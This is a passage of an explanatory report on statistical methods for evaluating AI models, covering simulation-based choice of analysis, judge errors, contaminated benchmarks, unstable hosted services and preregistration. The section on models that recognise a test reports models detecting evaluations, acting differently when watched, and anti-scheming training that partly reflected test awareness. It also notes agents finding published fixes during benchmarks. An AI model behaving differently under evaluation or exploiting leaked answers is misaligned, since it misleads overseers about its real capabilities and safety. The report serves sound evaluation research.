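A team that simulated only the nearly even site might choose the existing method PPI++ and get badly misleading intervals on a site that favours the leading models. The judge-only method has plenty of data but fails on both sites because it estimates the wrong quantity, as the paired test does with the biased judge.

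Coverage of 87% or 88% for a 90% interval may be due to chance, because these are the worst results among 45 pairs. With 1,000 trials, each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If all 45 intervals had exactly 90% coverage and the errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 88%. A selection rule based on the worst of many results therefore needs a larger tolerance than one based on a single result.

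The two weighted methods had acceptable coverage on both sites, so the team could choose between them on precision. When the site favoured the leading models, PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from weighted human preferences alone, and its mean squared error was 36% lower. It recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for the other method. A team that mainly wants to publish a complete ranking might decide that neither method is good enough with 10,000 comparisons.

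PP-Rank is Sargent and colleagues' own method, and their simulation probably makes the AI judge look more useful than it would be in practice. The simulated people were an AI model that always gave the same verdict on the same two answers. Real people are less consistent and may disagree with AI judges in ways that another AI model doesn't. A team choosing between these methods for its own site could replace some simulated preferences with real ones from pilot models, then check whether PP-Rank still had the advantage.

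## Where the unknown data-generating process breaks the analogy

A simulation compares analyses under the process its author programmed, and nobody knows what process will generate a new model's results. Medical researchers have the same problem, since no equation predicts which patients will recover. But a randomised trial gives them some knowledge that doesn't depend on such an equation, and an AI evaluation provides only part of that knowledge.

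| What researchers know | Randomised trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How each subject came to get a treatment | Yes, a computer assigned it at random | No assignment takes place, because every model usually answers every item |
| What the subjects were like beforehand | Yes, from measurements such as age and blood pressure | Partly, from each item's text and older models' results |
| Whom or what the subjects represent | Mostly: entry criteria define the population, though the patients are volunteers | Rarely, because few benchmarks define a population of items |
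| What the other treatment would have done | No | Yes, for these items, because the team can run both models on each |
| Whether the treatment stays the same | Usually, because the manufacturer controls the drug's composition | Often not, if a company hosts the model |

Random assignment is the most valuable of these. If a drug did nothing for anyone, every patient would have had the same outcome under either label, so shuffling the labels shows how large a gap chance alone could produce, without any theory of the disease. Swapping two models' results within items gives an equally exact test, but only of the hypothesis that the models have the same chance of success on every item, which is hardly ever true of two different models. To test whether their averages are equal over all questions of a certain kind, the team must treat its items as a random sample of those questions.

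Information about the items is also less useful than it seems. NIST's *New Report* on the study by Keller and colleagues describes a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond items and how difficult the items were for 22 models. Older models' results are probably a better guide, but only if the same items are hard for the new model.

### Items that nobody sampled

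The usual interval for performance on new items assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of similar items, but benchmark makers tend to collect what they can find, often from a few sources. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its software repairs from 12 code repositories, and a model that handles one repository well will tend to succeed on many of that repository's items.

If each source supplies m items and results within a source have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent. For 200 questions about 40 pieces of malware, m is 5. If ρ is 0.1 for the pilot models, the standard error should be √1.4, or 1.18, times its value for independent items. If ρ turns out to be 0.5 for the new model, the multiplier should be √3, or 1.73. Intervals planned from the pilots would then contain the true rate about 82%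 of the time instead of 95%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this kind of planning on SWE-bench Verified and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. For average success, a correlation estimated from separate pilot data typically predicted the extra uncertainty to within a few percent, and intervals widened accordingly had close to 95% coverage. For pass@16, coverage was only 85% and 76% when the maths items came from few sources. The paper also warns that ρ is specific to a model and benchmark, and that its results don't justify using one model's ρ to plan another's evaluation.

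### New models that differ from the pilots

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether language models form a population, partly because developers report results selectively and partly because models change over time. A trial's next patient will resemble earlier ones in most respects, whereas developers build the next model specifically to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

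Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, compared methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from 10% of the items. All but simple averaging also relied on patterns in older results from 30 other models. The table gives each method's typical error (the root mean squared error) in points.

| Method | Tested on similar models | Learned from the weaker half, tested on the top 30% |
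|---|---|---|
| Choose the most informative items, then fit a regression | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Model of item difficulty | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample of items | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random sample, adjusted using older models | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The method that did best on similar models did far worse than simple averaging on stronger ones. When Bowyer and colleagues instead held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, its error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92. Higher ability therefore reduced the method's accuracy more than an unfamiliar developer did, which is a bad sign for frontier evaluations, where the new model is often stronger than every pilot model.

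These methods predict scores, whereas a simulation for choosing an analysis only has to rank the candidate analyses correctly, which it might do even if it gets the new model's score wrong. But its estimates of power and coverage depend on the same patterns, such as which items are hard and how often two models fail together. The prompt settings that Thomas and colleagues studied also mostly lost their effect on the next model.

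### Leaked answers

A model may have trained on the test items or may find the answers during the evaluation. Suppose two models each solve 58% of fresh questions, but the new one has memorised the answers to 20 of the team's 200. It will score about 62%, and a valid statistical test may show a difference unrelated to ability.

This has affected major benchmarks. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination and design flaws kept it from meaningfully measuring software development ability.

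Pilot runs may not reveal the problem. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual after hiding each project's later history and blocking most network access, so that agents couldn't look up the published fix. Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than 1 point, but Opus 4.8 Max's changed by 9.1 points. A team that used Opus 4.6 as its pilot would have had little reason to include leaked answers in its simulation.

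### Models that recognise a test

Patients in a trial know they are in one, but the drug's chemistry is the same outside the trial. A model, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its average over the test items is then a different quantity from its average in real use, and more items or runs won't remove the difference.

The UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. According to figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Between the two models, the rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a team that counted such remarks in transcripts would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers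 altered models' awareness of being tested, and the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction from model to model. A correction estimated from pilots could therefore make the new model's result less accurate.

Training can change a model's ability and its recognition of tests at the same time. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's training of models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the measured improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

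Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment and checked that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish its records from real deployment data. Evaluators have to repeat that check for each new model, since a later one may be better at spotting the difference.

### Shared failures and changing services

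Real runs often fail together, but simulations usually generate failures independently. Suppose timeouts affect 5% of runs on average. If they occur independently, the share of timeouts in a 200-run evaluation has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If they instead come from a server fault that hits one evaluation in four and stops 20% of its runs, the average is still 5%, but the standard deviation is 8.7 percentage points. A few pilot evaluations might easily miss the fault.

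Better equipment reduces timeouts and errors. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, ran its tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceeded the length limit.

Companies that host models can also cause variation that their customers don't see. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports two preregistered attempts to use an AI judge to follow a solver's progress through arithmetic problems. The judge had to pass reliability checks before the research could begin, and it failed them both times.

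In the first attempt, the judge saw part of each of four solutions to a problem and estimated the probability that each would reach the right answer. When it repeated the estimates, they typically changed by only 0.7 percentage points, but the median correlation between the two rankings of the solutions was 0.40, below the 0.90 the plan required. For about 84% of problems, all four solutions were right or all were wrong, so the judge had almost nothing to rank. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 500 yes-or-no judgments per measurement, which would have taken 748,000 calls to the model, and the check still failed in all 500 repetitions.

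In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent identical ones at least 24 hours later. Preregistered follow-ups then repeated the requests on the same day and on different days, with other providers, and on a server the researchers' project controlled.

| Comparison | Identical rankings |
|---|---|
| Required by the plan | 99% |
| Same requests a day later | 78% |
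| Follow-up, same day (median) | 80.5% |
| Follow-up, different days (median) | 80.0% |
| Four providers, same day (medians) | 74.0–87.9% |
| Own server, quiet | 98.7% |
| Own server, busy | 89.3% |

The judge was about as unstable within an afternoon as it was from one day to the next. A repeat over five more days gave nearly the same figures, although one day was noticeably less stable than the others, with no warning beforehand. Providers' records didn't reveal the instability either. DeepSeek's service reported the same version label throughout, but only 87.9% of its repeated rankings matched.

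The check was very strict. In the original pair of 100 replies, the judge's top choice matched 95 times, and 98.6% of pairwise orderings were the same. A judge should do better when answers clearly differ than when they are nearly identical, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks created much of the difficulty. The result from their own server is more worrying for simulation, because disagreement rose from 1.3% to 10.8% when other jobs ran at the same time. A team that measured its noise on a quiet server could therefore underestimate it eightfold. Heavy load can cause this much instability, though the study can't show that it is the cause on commercial services.

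### Judges that miss some mistakes more than others

Even a fixed judge bias can make an otherwise good test give the wrong result, as the 4-point bias did in the simulation. A real judge's error may also vary with the model it is judging.

Zhu and Zhang tested this with arithmetic solutions containing errors of known size. They gave a judge one correct solution and nine wrong ones at a time, producing 3,060 comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. The judge ranked the right answer higher 79% of the time when the error was between 0.1% and 1% of the true value, and 99% of the time when it was between 10% and 100%. But most of this improvement came from differences in the kinds of mistake in each group. For four of the five kinds, larger errors were no easier to detect. When the mistake was a count that was off by one, the judge preferred the right answer in only a third of the comparisons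 with the largest errors, which is worse than guessing, though this was based on 36 comparisons.

Such a judge could pass very different shares of two models' wrong answers. Suppose it misses 2% of careless slips and 60% of subtle reasoning errors. If nine-tenths of a pilot's mistakes are slips, the judge passes about 8% of its wrong answers. A newer model that makes fewer slips might have equal numbers of each kind, and the judge would then pass 31%. The error rate measured on the pilot's answers would be accurate for those answers but far too low for the new model's.

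### Randomness that the evaluator creates

An evaluator also introduces some randomness deliberately and knows its probabilities exactly. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from the imagined process that produced the pool of items. Inferences that rely only on the evaluator's own random choices need no assumptions about where the pool came from or how the model works.

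**Items from a pool.** Suppose the cybersecurity team has a fixed pool of 3,000 questions, picks 200 at random, and the new model gets 130 right. With n items from a pool of N, the standard error for the whole pool is

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n × (1 − n/N)),

or 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from 58.6% to 71.4%. This interval is about as reliable if the questions come in related groups, if the model is unlike any pilot, or even if it has memorised part of the pool. It covers only those 3,000 questions, though. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend treating the evaluation set as a fixed population in this way, partly because the result keeps its meaning as systems and users change.

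If a team runs the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a busy afternoon server will make the new model look worse. Shuffling the order of all 400 runs gives each model the same chance of running while the server is busy. This doesn't recover the lost runs, but it prevents them from systematically favouring one model. If a judge prefers whichever answer it sees first, shuffling the order of the two answers likewise prevents that preference from systematically favouring one model.

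Fresh random seeds let a team measure how much the score varies on the same items. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' randomness setting at zero. On a hosted service, the team may not control the seed. Zhu and Zhang tried one service that rejected any request that included a seed.

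Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's errors on the new model, whatever their cause, but only if experts grade a random sample of the model's answers. Suppose the experts would accept 640 of 1,000 answers, but each bad answer is twice as likely to be graded as each good one, perhaps because users complain about the bad ones. The experts will then accept about 640 of every 640 + 2 × 360 answers they grade, or 47% instead of 64%. Grading more answers selected this way narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

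Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this on PRISM, a set of conversations in which users rated every response. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. A team may still check some outputs more often than others if it sets the sampling probabilities itself. For example, it could check the answers that the judge marked as failures at twice the rate of the others and give each of those grades half the weight.

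| What the evaluator randomises | What follows from that alone | What needs further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which items to use from a fixed pool | The model's average on the pool | Its average on other questions |
| The order of runs | A comparison that changes in the service don't systematically favour | Either model's performance next month |
| Which outputs experts check | The share of these outputs that experts would accept | The judge's accuracy on the next model |

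Anything in the right-hand column depends partly on a guess about the data-generating process, and a team has several ways to test such guesses.

### Simulating thousands of processes

A team can try many simulated processes instead of trusting one. Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023) did this in *All models are wrong, but which are useful?* for methods of estimating a treatment's effect from non-randomised data. They criticise ordinary simulation studies for using a few hand-picked settings that may favour the researchers' preferred method. They also warn against building simulations closely on one real dataset, because using the same data to choose a method and then apply it can make the final inference unreliable.

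Each of their artificial studies had a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome, and six background characteristics. A program drew 3,000 processes at random, varying how strongly the characteristics affected treatment and outcome and how they interacted. The target was 250 datasets from each process at each of three sample sizes, but about 21% of the attempts failed to meet the constraints, which left 1,773,000 datasets. The researchers then reported how each method's performance varied across the processes, including the share of processes in which its bias exceeded a given amount.

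The table compares propensity score weighting with a version of TMLE that uses machine learning. It gives the median coverage of 95% intervals when the treatment had the same effect on everyone.

| Processes | People per dataset | Weighting | TMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 1,000 | 96% | 95% |
| Up to three-way interactions | 100 | 91% | 96% |
| Up to three-way interactions | 500 | 70% | 94% |
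| Up to three-way interactions | 1,000 | 47% | 94% |

The choice hardly mattered for simple processes, but for complex ones weighting got worse as the samples grew, because its bias remained while its intervals narrowed. With 1,000 people, the coverage of weighting ranged from 2% to 93% across the middle half of the complex processes, so someone who picked a single process could have made weighting look almost adequate or useless.

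An AI team could similarly vary the correlation between related items, the share of leaked answers, the judge's error rate for each model, and whether improvements are concentrated on a few items. It could then apply a worst-case rule, keeping only candidates that stay within the error limits in every process. This rule is stricter than the approach of Rudolph and colleagues, who described the whole range of results instead of selecting on the worst.

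If the team simulates thousands of data-generating processes, the worst measured results will partly reflect chance, so the team should rerun the processes that produced them with many more datasets before rejecting anything.

The choice of range is a harder problem, because it can decide which candidates survive, as the size of the simulated judge bias did earlier. The team can't use the rule to determine which range is realistic. Every process that Rudolph and colleagues drew also assumed that the researchers had recorded all the common causes of treatment and outcome, so none of the 3,000 could show what happens when that assumption is false. Similarly, an AI team that never simulates a model recognising a test can't learn from its simulations how that recognition would affect the analysis, however many processes it tries.

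### Testing the simulator on a later model

A team with several generations of pilot studies can check its simulator by fitting it to all but the newest pilot, then comparing the simulated results with that pilot's real ones. The team should compare how much results vary between runs, how often the models fail on the same items, how many runs time out, and how often the judge is wrong, all of which matter more than the total score.

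Recent pilot data are the most useful. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) sorted 84 models by release date and predicted the newest third's benchmark scores from either the oldest or the middle third. Predictions from the middle third were better.

A method that predicts the abilities of one generation of models well may fail on the next. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had AI judges compare transcripts from benchmarks that had become too easy, and used the comparisons to predict models' abilities. The researchers calibrated the method on earlier models and tested it on eight models from each later period. It worked consistently well for coding and cybersecurity. In maths and science, it failed to beat a simple baseline in 4 of 10 periods, including early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026 for maths. A team that had checked its maths predictions only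 in a period when the method worked would have been overconfident about the next period.

### Inputs with known answers

Teams can also test a scoring method on material they have deliberately damaged. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had a language model damage correct reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores to the more heavily damaged texts. They ranked several automatic metrics by how well they did this, then checked whether human ratings of real outputs produced the same ranking.

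For questions about regional knowledge in Czech, the correlation between the two rankings reached 0.96. For news summaries, it was 0.83 when one model did the damage and 0.04 when another did. For translation from English to Czech, it never exceeded 0.5. The method seemed to work very well for translation from Czech to Ukrainian, but partly because one family of metrics failed on Cyrillic text, which made the bad metrics easy to identify.

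A team could use the same approach to compare candidate judges before the new model's results arrive. It should use different models to damage the texts and to judge them, since Eigler and colleagues consider the results circular otherwise. It also needs at least a few human ratings to confirm that the artificial ranking is right for its kind of task. Even then, the damaged texts contain the mistakes the team asked for, and the judge may be much worse at noticing the mistakes the new model makes.

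### A rule for abandoning the analysis

These checks can't cover every possibility, so the team should decide beforehand which findings would make it drop the planned analysis. It might do so if the judge disagrees with experts too often on a random sample of the new model's outputs, or if repeated requests produce very different scores. The team can measure both before it compares the two models' results.

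The threshold needs testing too. Zhu and Zhang required 99% of rankings to match without first measuring what was achievable. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their total calls would have shown that neither of their two requirements could be met. They now recommend running a pilot and then simulating the rule, which should pass a sound set-up at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10% of the time.

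In the server results, 98.7% of rankings matched on the quiet server and 89.3% on the busy one. Suppose the quiet server counts as healthy and the busy one as faulty. If each of the 100 repeated requests matches or fails to match independently, a rule that requires at least 99 matches passes the quiet server only about 63% of the time. Requiring at least 95 matches passes the quiet server more than 99% of the time and the busy server about 4% of the time, which meets both targets.

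If the team abandons its planned analysis, it can still publish the model's average on the pool and describe what went wrong. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think evaluations are worth running even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them. In that case, they say, developers shouldn't draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests or use the results to argue that the model is safe.

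### Why simulation can't establish what a score means

Suppose every check succeeds and the new model's success rate is 65%. The team still needs a reason to think this number measures cybersecurity skill. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* treats this as a question about generalising from a score to a claim, and puts it before questions about precision.

A simulation can't show whether an evaluation's score measures ability, because the analyst who writes the simulation chooses both the "true ability" and the rule that turns it into right and wrong answers. If a model with an ability of 65% solves 65% of items on average under that rule, the score will be a valid measure of ability in every simulated dataset. The analyst could write a different rule, in which part of the score comes from recognising familiar wording, but would then have to invent how large that part is.

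Two models could get the same 130 questions right, one by working out the answers and the other by relying on patterns in how such questions are usually written. Every candidate analysis would give both models the same estimate, interval and P value, and more simulation wouldn't separate them. The team would have to look beyond the results, for example by asking experts whether the questions require the skill, rewording them to remove the patterns, or comparing scores with how well models do actual security work.

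Statistical models that estimate a hidden "capability" from many benchmarks also have this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that they can measure a language model's scale instead, because larger models tend to do better on most tests.

Medicine faces this difficulty too. The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors had taken as a sign that they would save lives. Only by counting deaths did researchers discover that the drugs increased them. AI evaluators can sometimes check a substitute measure against the real outcome too, for instance by testing whether a coding score predicts how much of a model's work programmers accept. For the most serious dangers, they can't wait for the real outcome, so they have to rely on substitute tasks. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators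 might be able to show that a model that fails the substitute task can't do the dangerous one, if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show this for AI systems acting on their own, which might find a route that doesn't require the tested skill.

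## Registering the plan and handling deviations

A team that has chosen its analysis by simulation has to record the choice where outsiders can check it later. The record is a statistical analysis plan (SAP), as in a clinical trial, but it also has to cover details such as the prompt and the scoring code, because changing these can alter the result as much as changing the statistical test.

### What the plan contains and when the team freezes it

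The team freezes the plan in two stages, as Nance and colleagues do in their medical examples. It freezes the simulation design before running the simulation. It then freezes the whole document, including the simulation results and the chosen analysis, before the first scored run of the model under test.

```
STAGE 1: freeze before the simulation
 1 Estimand      system, item population, outcome per run,
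                 disrupting events, summary measure
 2 Decision      what the team will conclude from each possible result
 3 Items         source, number, version, file hash, who has seen them
 4 Models        exact versions, providers, settings; pilot models;
                 any earlier contact with the model under test
 5 Harness       code version, full prompts, tools, limits, retries
 6 Scoring       code version, answer key; judge model and its prompt;
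                 how the team picks outputs for experts to grade
 7 Candidates    every analysis, as working code
 8 Simulation    code, scenarios, repetitions, random seeds,
                 error limits, selection rule, tie-break, fallback

STAGE 2: freeze before the first scored run
 9 Simulation    results for every candidate in every scenario
10 Analysis      chosen estimator, interval and test; which one decides
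11 Sensitivity   a few named variations on the main analysis
12 Stopping      number of items and runs; any early looks
13 Abandonment   checks, thresholds, what to publish if they fail
14 Foreseeable   "if this happens, we will do that"
   problems

AFTER THE RUN
15 Deviations    date, reason, who decided, what they had seen
16 Results       the registered analysis, whatever else is reported
```

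The harness and scoring code belong in the first stage because the pilot results depend on them. If the team later raises the token limit, the pilot data come from a different evaluation, so the team has to collect new pilot data and repeat the simulation. If no candidate passes, the team can write a new version of the first stage, perhaps with more items, but it should keep the old version on file.

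The plan should list only a few sensitivity analyses, so that readers don't have to wonder how many variations the researchers tried. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four preregistered studies of how changes to the harness affect small open models. In their study of Qwen3-14B, a stricter scoring rule changed one of 13 main verdicts, on whether a simple setting was nearly as good as a more elaborate one, which shows that this conclusion depends on the scorer. The few other sensitivity analyses changed none of the verdicts.

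### Two existing templates

Evaluators can start from *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for any kind of AI evaluation, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. It has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions. The paper applies the protocol to six cases, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements, a test of a customer service agent, and a choice between two face recognition systems.

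*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a narrower template, for experiments that treat AI models somewhat like participants in a psychology study.

| | PREP-Eval | Vaccaro's template |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers specify the analysis | Step 2.3, with registration at step 3.2 | Before data collection |
| Pilot tests | Step 4.1, after registration | Before registration, with their history disclosed |
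| Changes to the plan | Allowed after a first look at the data (5.1); reported at the end (6.4) | Allowed if disclosed and justified |
| Simulation to choose the analysis | Not among the listed steps | Not in the paper's description |

Vaccaro's template is more specific about AI. Researchers using it register the exact model version, the randomness settings, the token and retry limits, and every prompt word for word. If they use an AI judge, they also register its version and prompt, and what they will do when it refuses to score an answer. They report how many prompts they tried and which models they tested during development. Readers should know this because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have registered the one that gave the expected result, though trying that many is not necessarily wrong.

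PREP-Eval is looser. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone" and let evaluators return to earlier stages. In step 5.1, evaluators explore the data, look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. This resembles a clinical trial's blind review, but PREP-Eval's listed steps include no masking, so a team that follows them could adjust its analysis after seeing which model is ahead. Evaluators should mask the comparison at this step or explore data from pilot models instead.

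In both templates, researchers justify their analysis in words and don't have to show that it works on data with a known answer. A team can add this check to PREP-Eval between steps 2.3 and 3.2, but it would have to run the pilot tests earlier because the simulation needs their results.

### What a file hash proves

Researchers commonly protect a plan with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If a team publishes the hash of its plan in March and the plan itself in June, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the plan has not changed since March. The team can therefore keep its plan or test items secret until the evaluation is over.

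Zhang, who tested models on invented laws of physics, put the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts for each set of laws into one file. Zhang wrote the file's hash into its header and tagged that version in git, a version control system. A program recalculated the hash whenever anyone submitted a change and rejected the change if the hash no longer matched the one in the header. Zhang's software also compared the model version named in each reply with the registered one, and stopped if they differed.

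This catches accidental and casual edits. It's weaker against someone determined to cheat, because the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, and git takes its dates from the author's computer. An independent record of the date, such as one from a public registry, is better. One such registry, the Open Science Framework, now has more than 100,000 registrations by Vaccaro's count. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, in *Analysis Plan Registration* (2023), posted a locked plan for a study still under way and pointed readers to GitHub, which hosts git repositories, to check the upload date.

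Even a perfectly dated hash leaves most of a reader's questions open.

| What a reader wants to know | What would help to show it |
|---|---|
| Is this the same plan the team hashed? | A matching hash |
| Did the plan exist on that date? | A copy of the hash held by an independent registry |
| Had anyone already tried the analysis on this model? | Restricted access, or a plan written for a model not yet released |
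| Did the team register other plans and hide them? | A registry that eventually publishes every plan |
| Did the team run the registered code? | Complete logs, and someone who reruns the code |
| Is the code correct? | Checks of the inputs, and simple baselines |

The last row is easy to overlook. Before their preregistered studies, Xu and Chen found a harness that appeared to improve results, and the gain held up on a second set of items. An audit then showed that their software had been sending each question's reference answer to the model. Repeating the test couldn't reveal this, because every request contained the answer. They later put six known defects into a working pipeline, one at a time, and checked whether a repeat on new items would confirm the false result. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. Hashing a pipeline also preserves any faults in it, so a team should read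 some of the actual requests before freezing anything.

### Work done before the freeze

Researchers can disclose earlier contact with the data even if they can't undo it. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, rescored existing model predictions with different answer keys and thresholds to see whether the ranking changed. They froze and hashed their protocol at 14:59 on 3 October 2026, but one of their three main comparisons used only existing results, and another relied on three training runs from mid-September. They disclose both and call this part of the study "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered". That seems fair, since the freeze limited what they could do afterwards, but they may already have known roughly what the data would show.

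Their log of later changes begins at 15:01 the same day and has 147 timestamped amendments, but few readers will work through them all to find the ones that matter.

The protocol also contradicted itself. One clause defined a main comparison by a statistic calculated over 15 random seeds, while another section named a different primary metric. The statistic was negative for 13 of the 15 seeds, but the metric was positive on average. Lu and colleagues had used the metric in their significance test, and they downgraded the result to preliminary. A hash can't prevent such a contradiction. A team is more likely to catch it by writing the estimand in one place and running the analysis code on simulated data before the freeze, because the code can calculate only one of the two measures.

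Pilot tests can also reveal results. Xu and Chen limited their pilot to 700 items, which they excluded from the later analysis. The pilot still showed the likely direction of the results for two of their four hypotheses, and they twice changed the set of main tests for one of them after seeing pilot figures. All of this happened before the freeze, so it wasn't a deviation, but they report it anyway.

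### Classifying deviations

Something nearly always goes wrong in a large evaluation. A trial's statisticians can amend their plan while the treatment assignments are still hidden, and an AI team can do the same while its comparison is masked. A change should be judged mainly by whether the people who made it had seen results that could influence them, and also by whether they had any choice about making it.

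| | Before anyone saw the comparison | After someone saw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forced**, such as a provider withdrawing a model | Amend the plan and continue | Follow the rule in the plan if it has one; otherwise report the result with and without the affected runs |
| **Chosen**, such as a better way to treat timeouts | Amend the plan, give the reason, and repeat the simulation if the change affects it | Base the conclusion on the registered analysis and label the new one exploratory |

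Suppose the cybersecurity team registered that timeouts count as failures, and its registered analysis finds no significant difference. Afterwards, someone argues convincingly that the timeouts should be dropped, and dropping them makes the difference significant. The team can publish both results, but its conclusion is still the registered result of no significant difference. If it thinks the new analysis answers a better question, it can register that analysis for another evaluation with new items.

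It can be hard to tell whether a change to the plan was made before or after seeing the results, because an analyst may have seen only the pooled score or one model's results, or inferred something from a colleague's reaction. The log should therefore record what each person had seen as well as the date. Xu and Chen keep an exposure log and state in each addition to their plans what they had already seen.

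Forced changes can also bias the result. Suppose that after the comparison, the cybersecurity team finds wrong answers in the key for three questions that the new model got right and the old one got wrong. The team has to correct the key, which raises the number of questions that only the new model got right from 34 to 37 and lowers the P value from 0.057 to 0.024. But if the team had looked for errors only among the questions where the new model was marked wrong, it would have found only errors that hurt the new model. It should have experts check all 200 answers in the key without seeing either model's answers, and report the results under both the original and corrected keys.

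The team can avoid some deviations by writing rules for likely problems. Xu and Chen had a rule for changing the graphics processor (GPU) that ran their models. On 8 October 2026 their account ran out of money, the hosting platform shut down their machine, and they moved to another GPU of the same type. As the rule required, they repeated a consistency check. They also reran 900 requests for each of three models and got identical output, so they kept the main analysis. They discarded the one evaluation that the shutdown had interrupted and reran it from the beginning.

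Vaccaro recommends similar rules for planned changes. For example, researchers might register that they will give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

If the plan has no rule for an omission, even a small one can change the status of a whole study. Xu and Chen registered their last study on 3 November 2026, but failed to commit some of the hashes before they began the replication runs, and recorded the deviation only after they knew the results. They then downgraded every result in the study from confirmatory to descriptive. The omission may not have changed any numbers, and some researchers would have just mentioned it in a footnote. But downgrading everything meant that nobody who had seen the results had to decide which findings should stay confirmatory.

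### Objections

Vaccaro argues that pre-registration is still needed when experiments are cheap, because low cost makes selective reporting worse. She is responding to Horton and colleagues, who argue that pre-registration helps in ordinary research because experiments cost too much to repeat until one works, but that it adds little when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In a demonstration, she tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

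Sharing the code so that others can rerun it is also useful, but outsiders see only the version that the researchers kept. They would have to guess which alternatives to try, and pay for the runs.

People who test for dangerous capabilities have a more serious objection. They must keep improving prompts and tools, because a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless, and a plan frozen too early would lock in the weak harness. The team can solve this by separating the search for a better harness from the scored run. It registers how long it will search, on which items and with what budget, then freezes the best harness and applies it to items not used in the search. Xu and Chen did this with an automatic prompt search, using 40% of the items for searching, 20% for a first check and 40% for the final test. On the final test items of a benchmark about ageing, the search raised Qwen3-14B's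 accuracy from 20.3% to 54.0% in one run and 54.5% in another.

Someone may find a much better prompt the day after the scored run. If the new prompt lets the model complete an attack that it had failed, and the evaluators confirm that the attack works, the model has the ability, whether or not anyone planned the test, and the developer should act on it. But a claim that the model *lacks* an ability needs a registered search, because a team could otherwise stop searching as soon as it had a reassuring result.

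Release schedules are another obstacle, since a company may give evaluators only a few days with a new model. But most of the plan doesn't depend on the model, so a team can write and simulate it using pilot models before access begins. Later plans can also reuse earlier ones. Xu and Chen froze their second plan less than a week after their first, keeping the rules and changing mainly the model and the number of tests. The staff time needed for the first plan is a bigger obstacle, and a team that has never simulated its analysis is unlikely to manage it in the week of a release.

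Plans can also become a formality, as the unexplained discrepancies that Cro and colleagues found in clinical trials suggest. Carro and colleagues argue that fact sheets evaluators fill in afterwards can make questionable practices look respectable, and a vague registered plan could do the same. Automatic checks like Zhang's help with the parts of a plan that are code. Someone outside the team has to compare the other parts with the report, and few people currently have a reason to.

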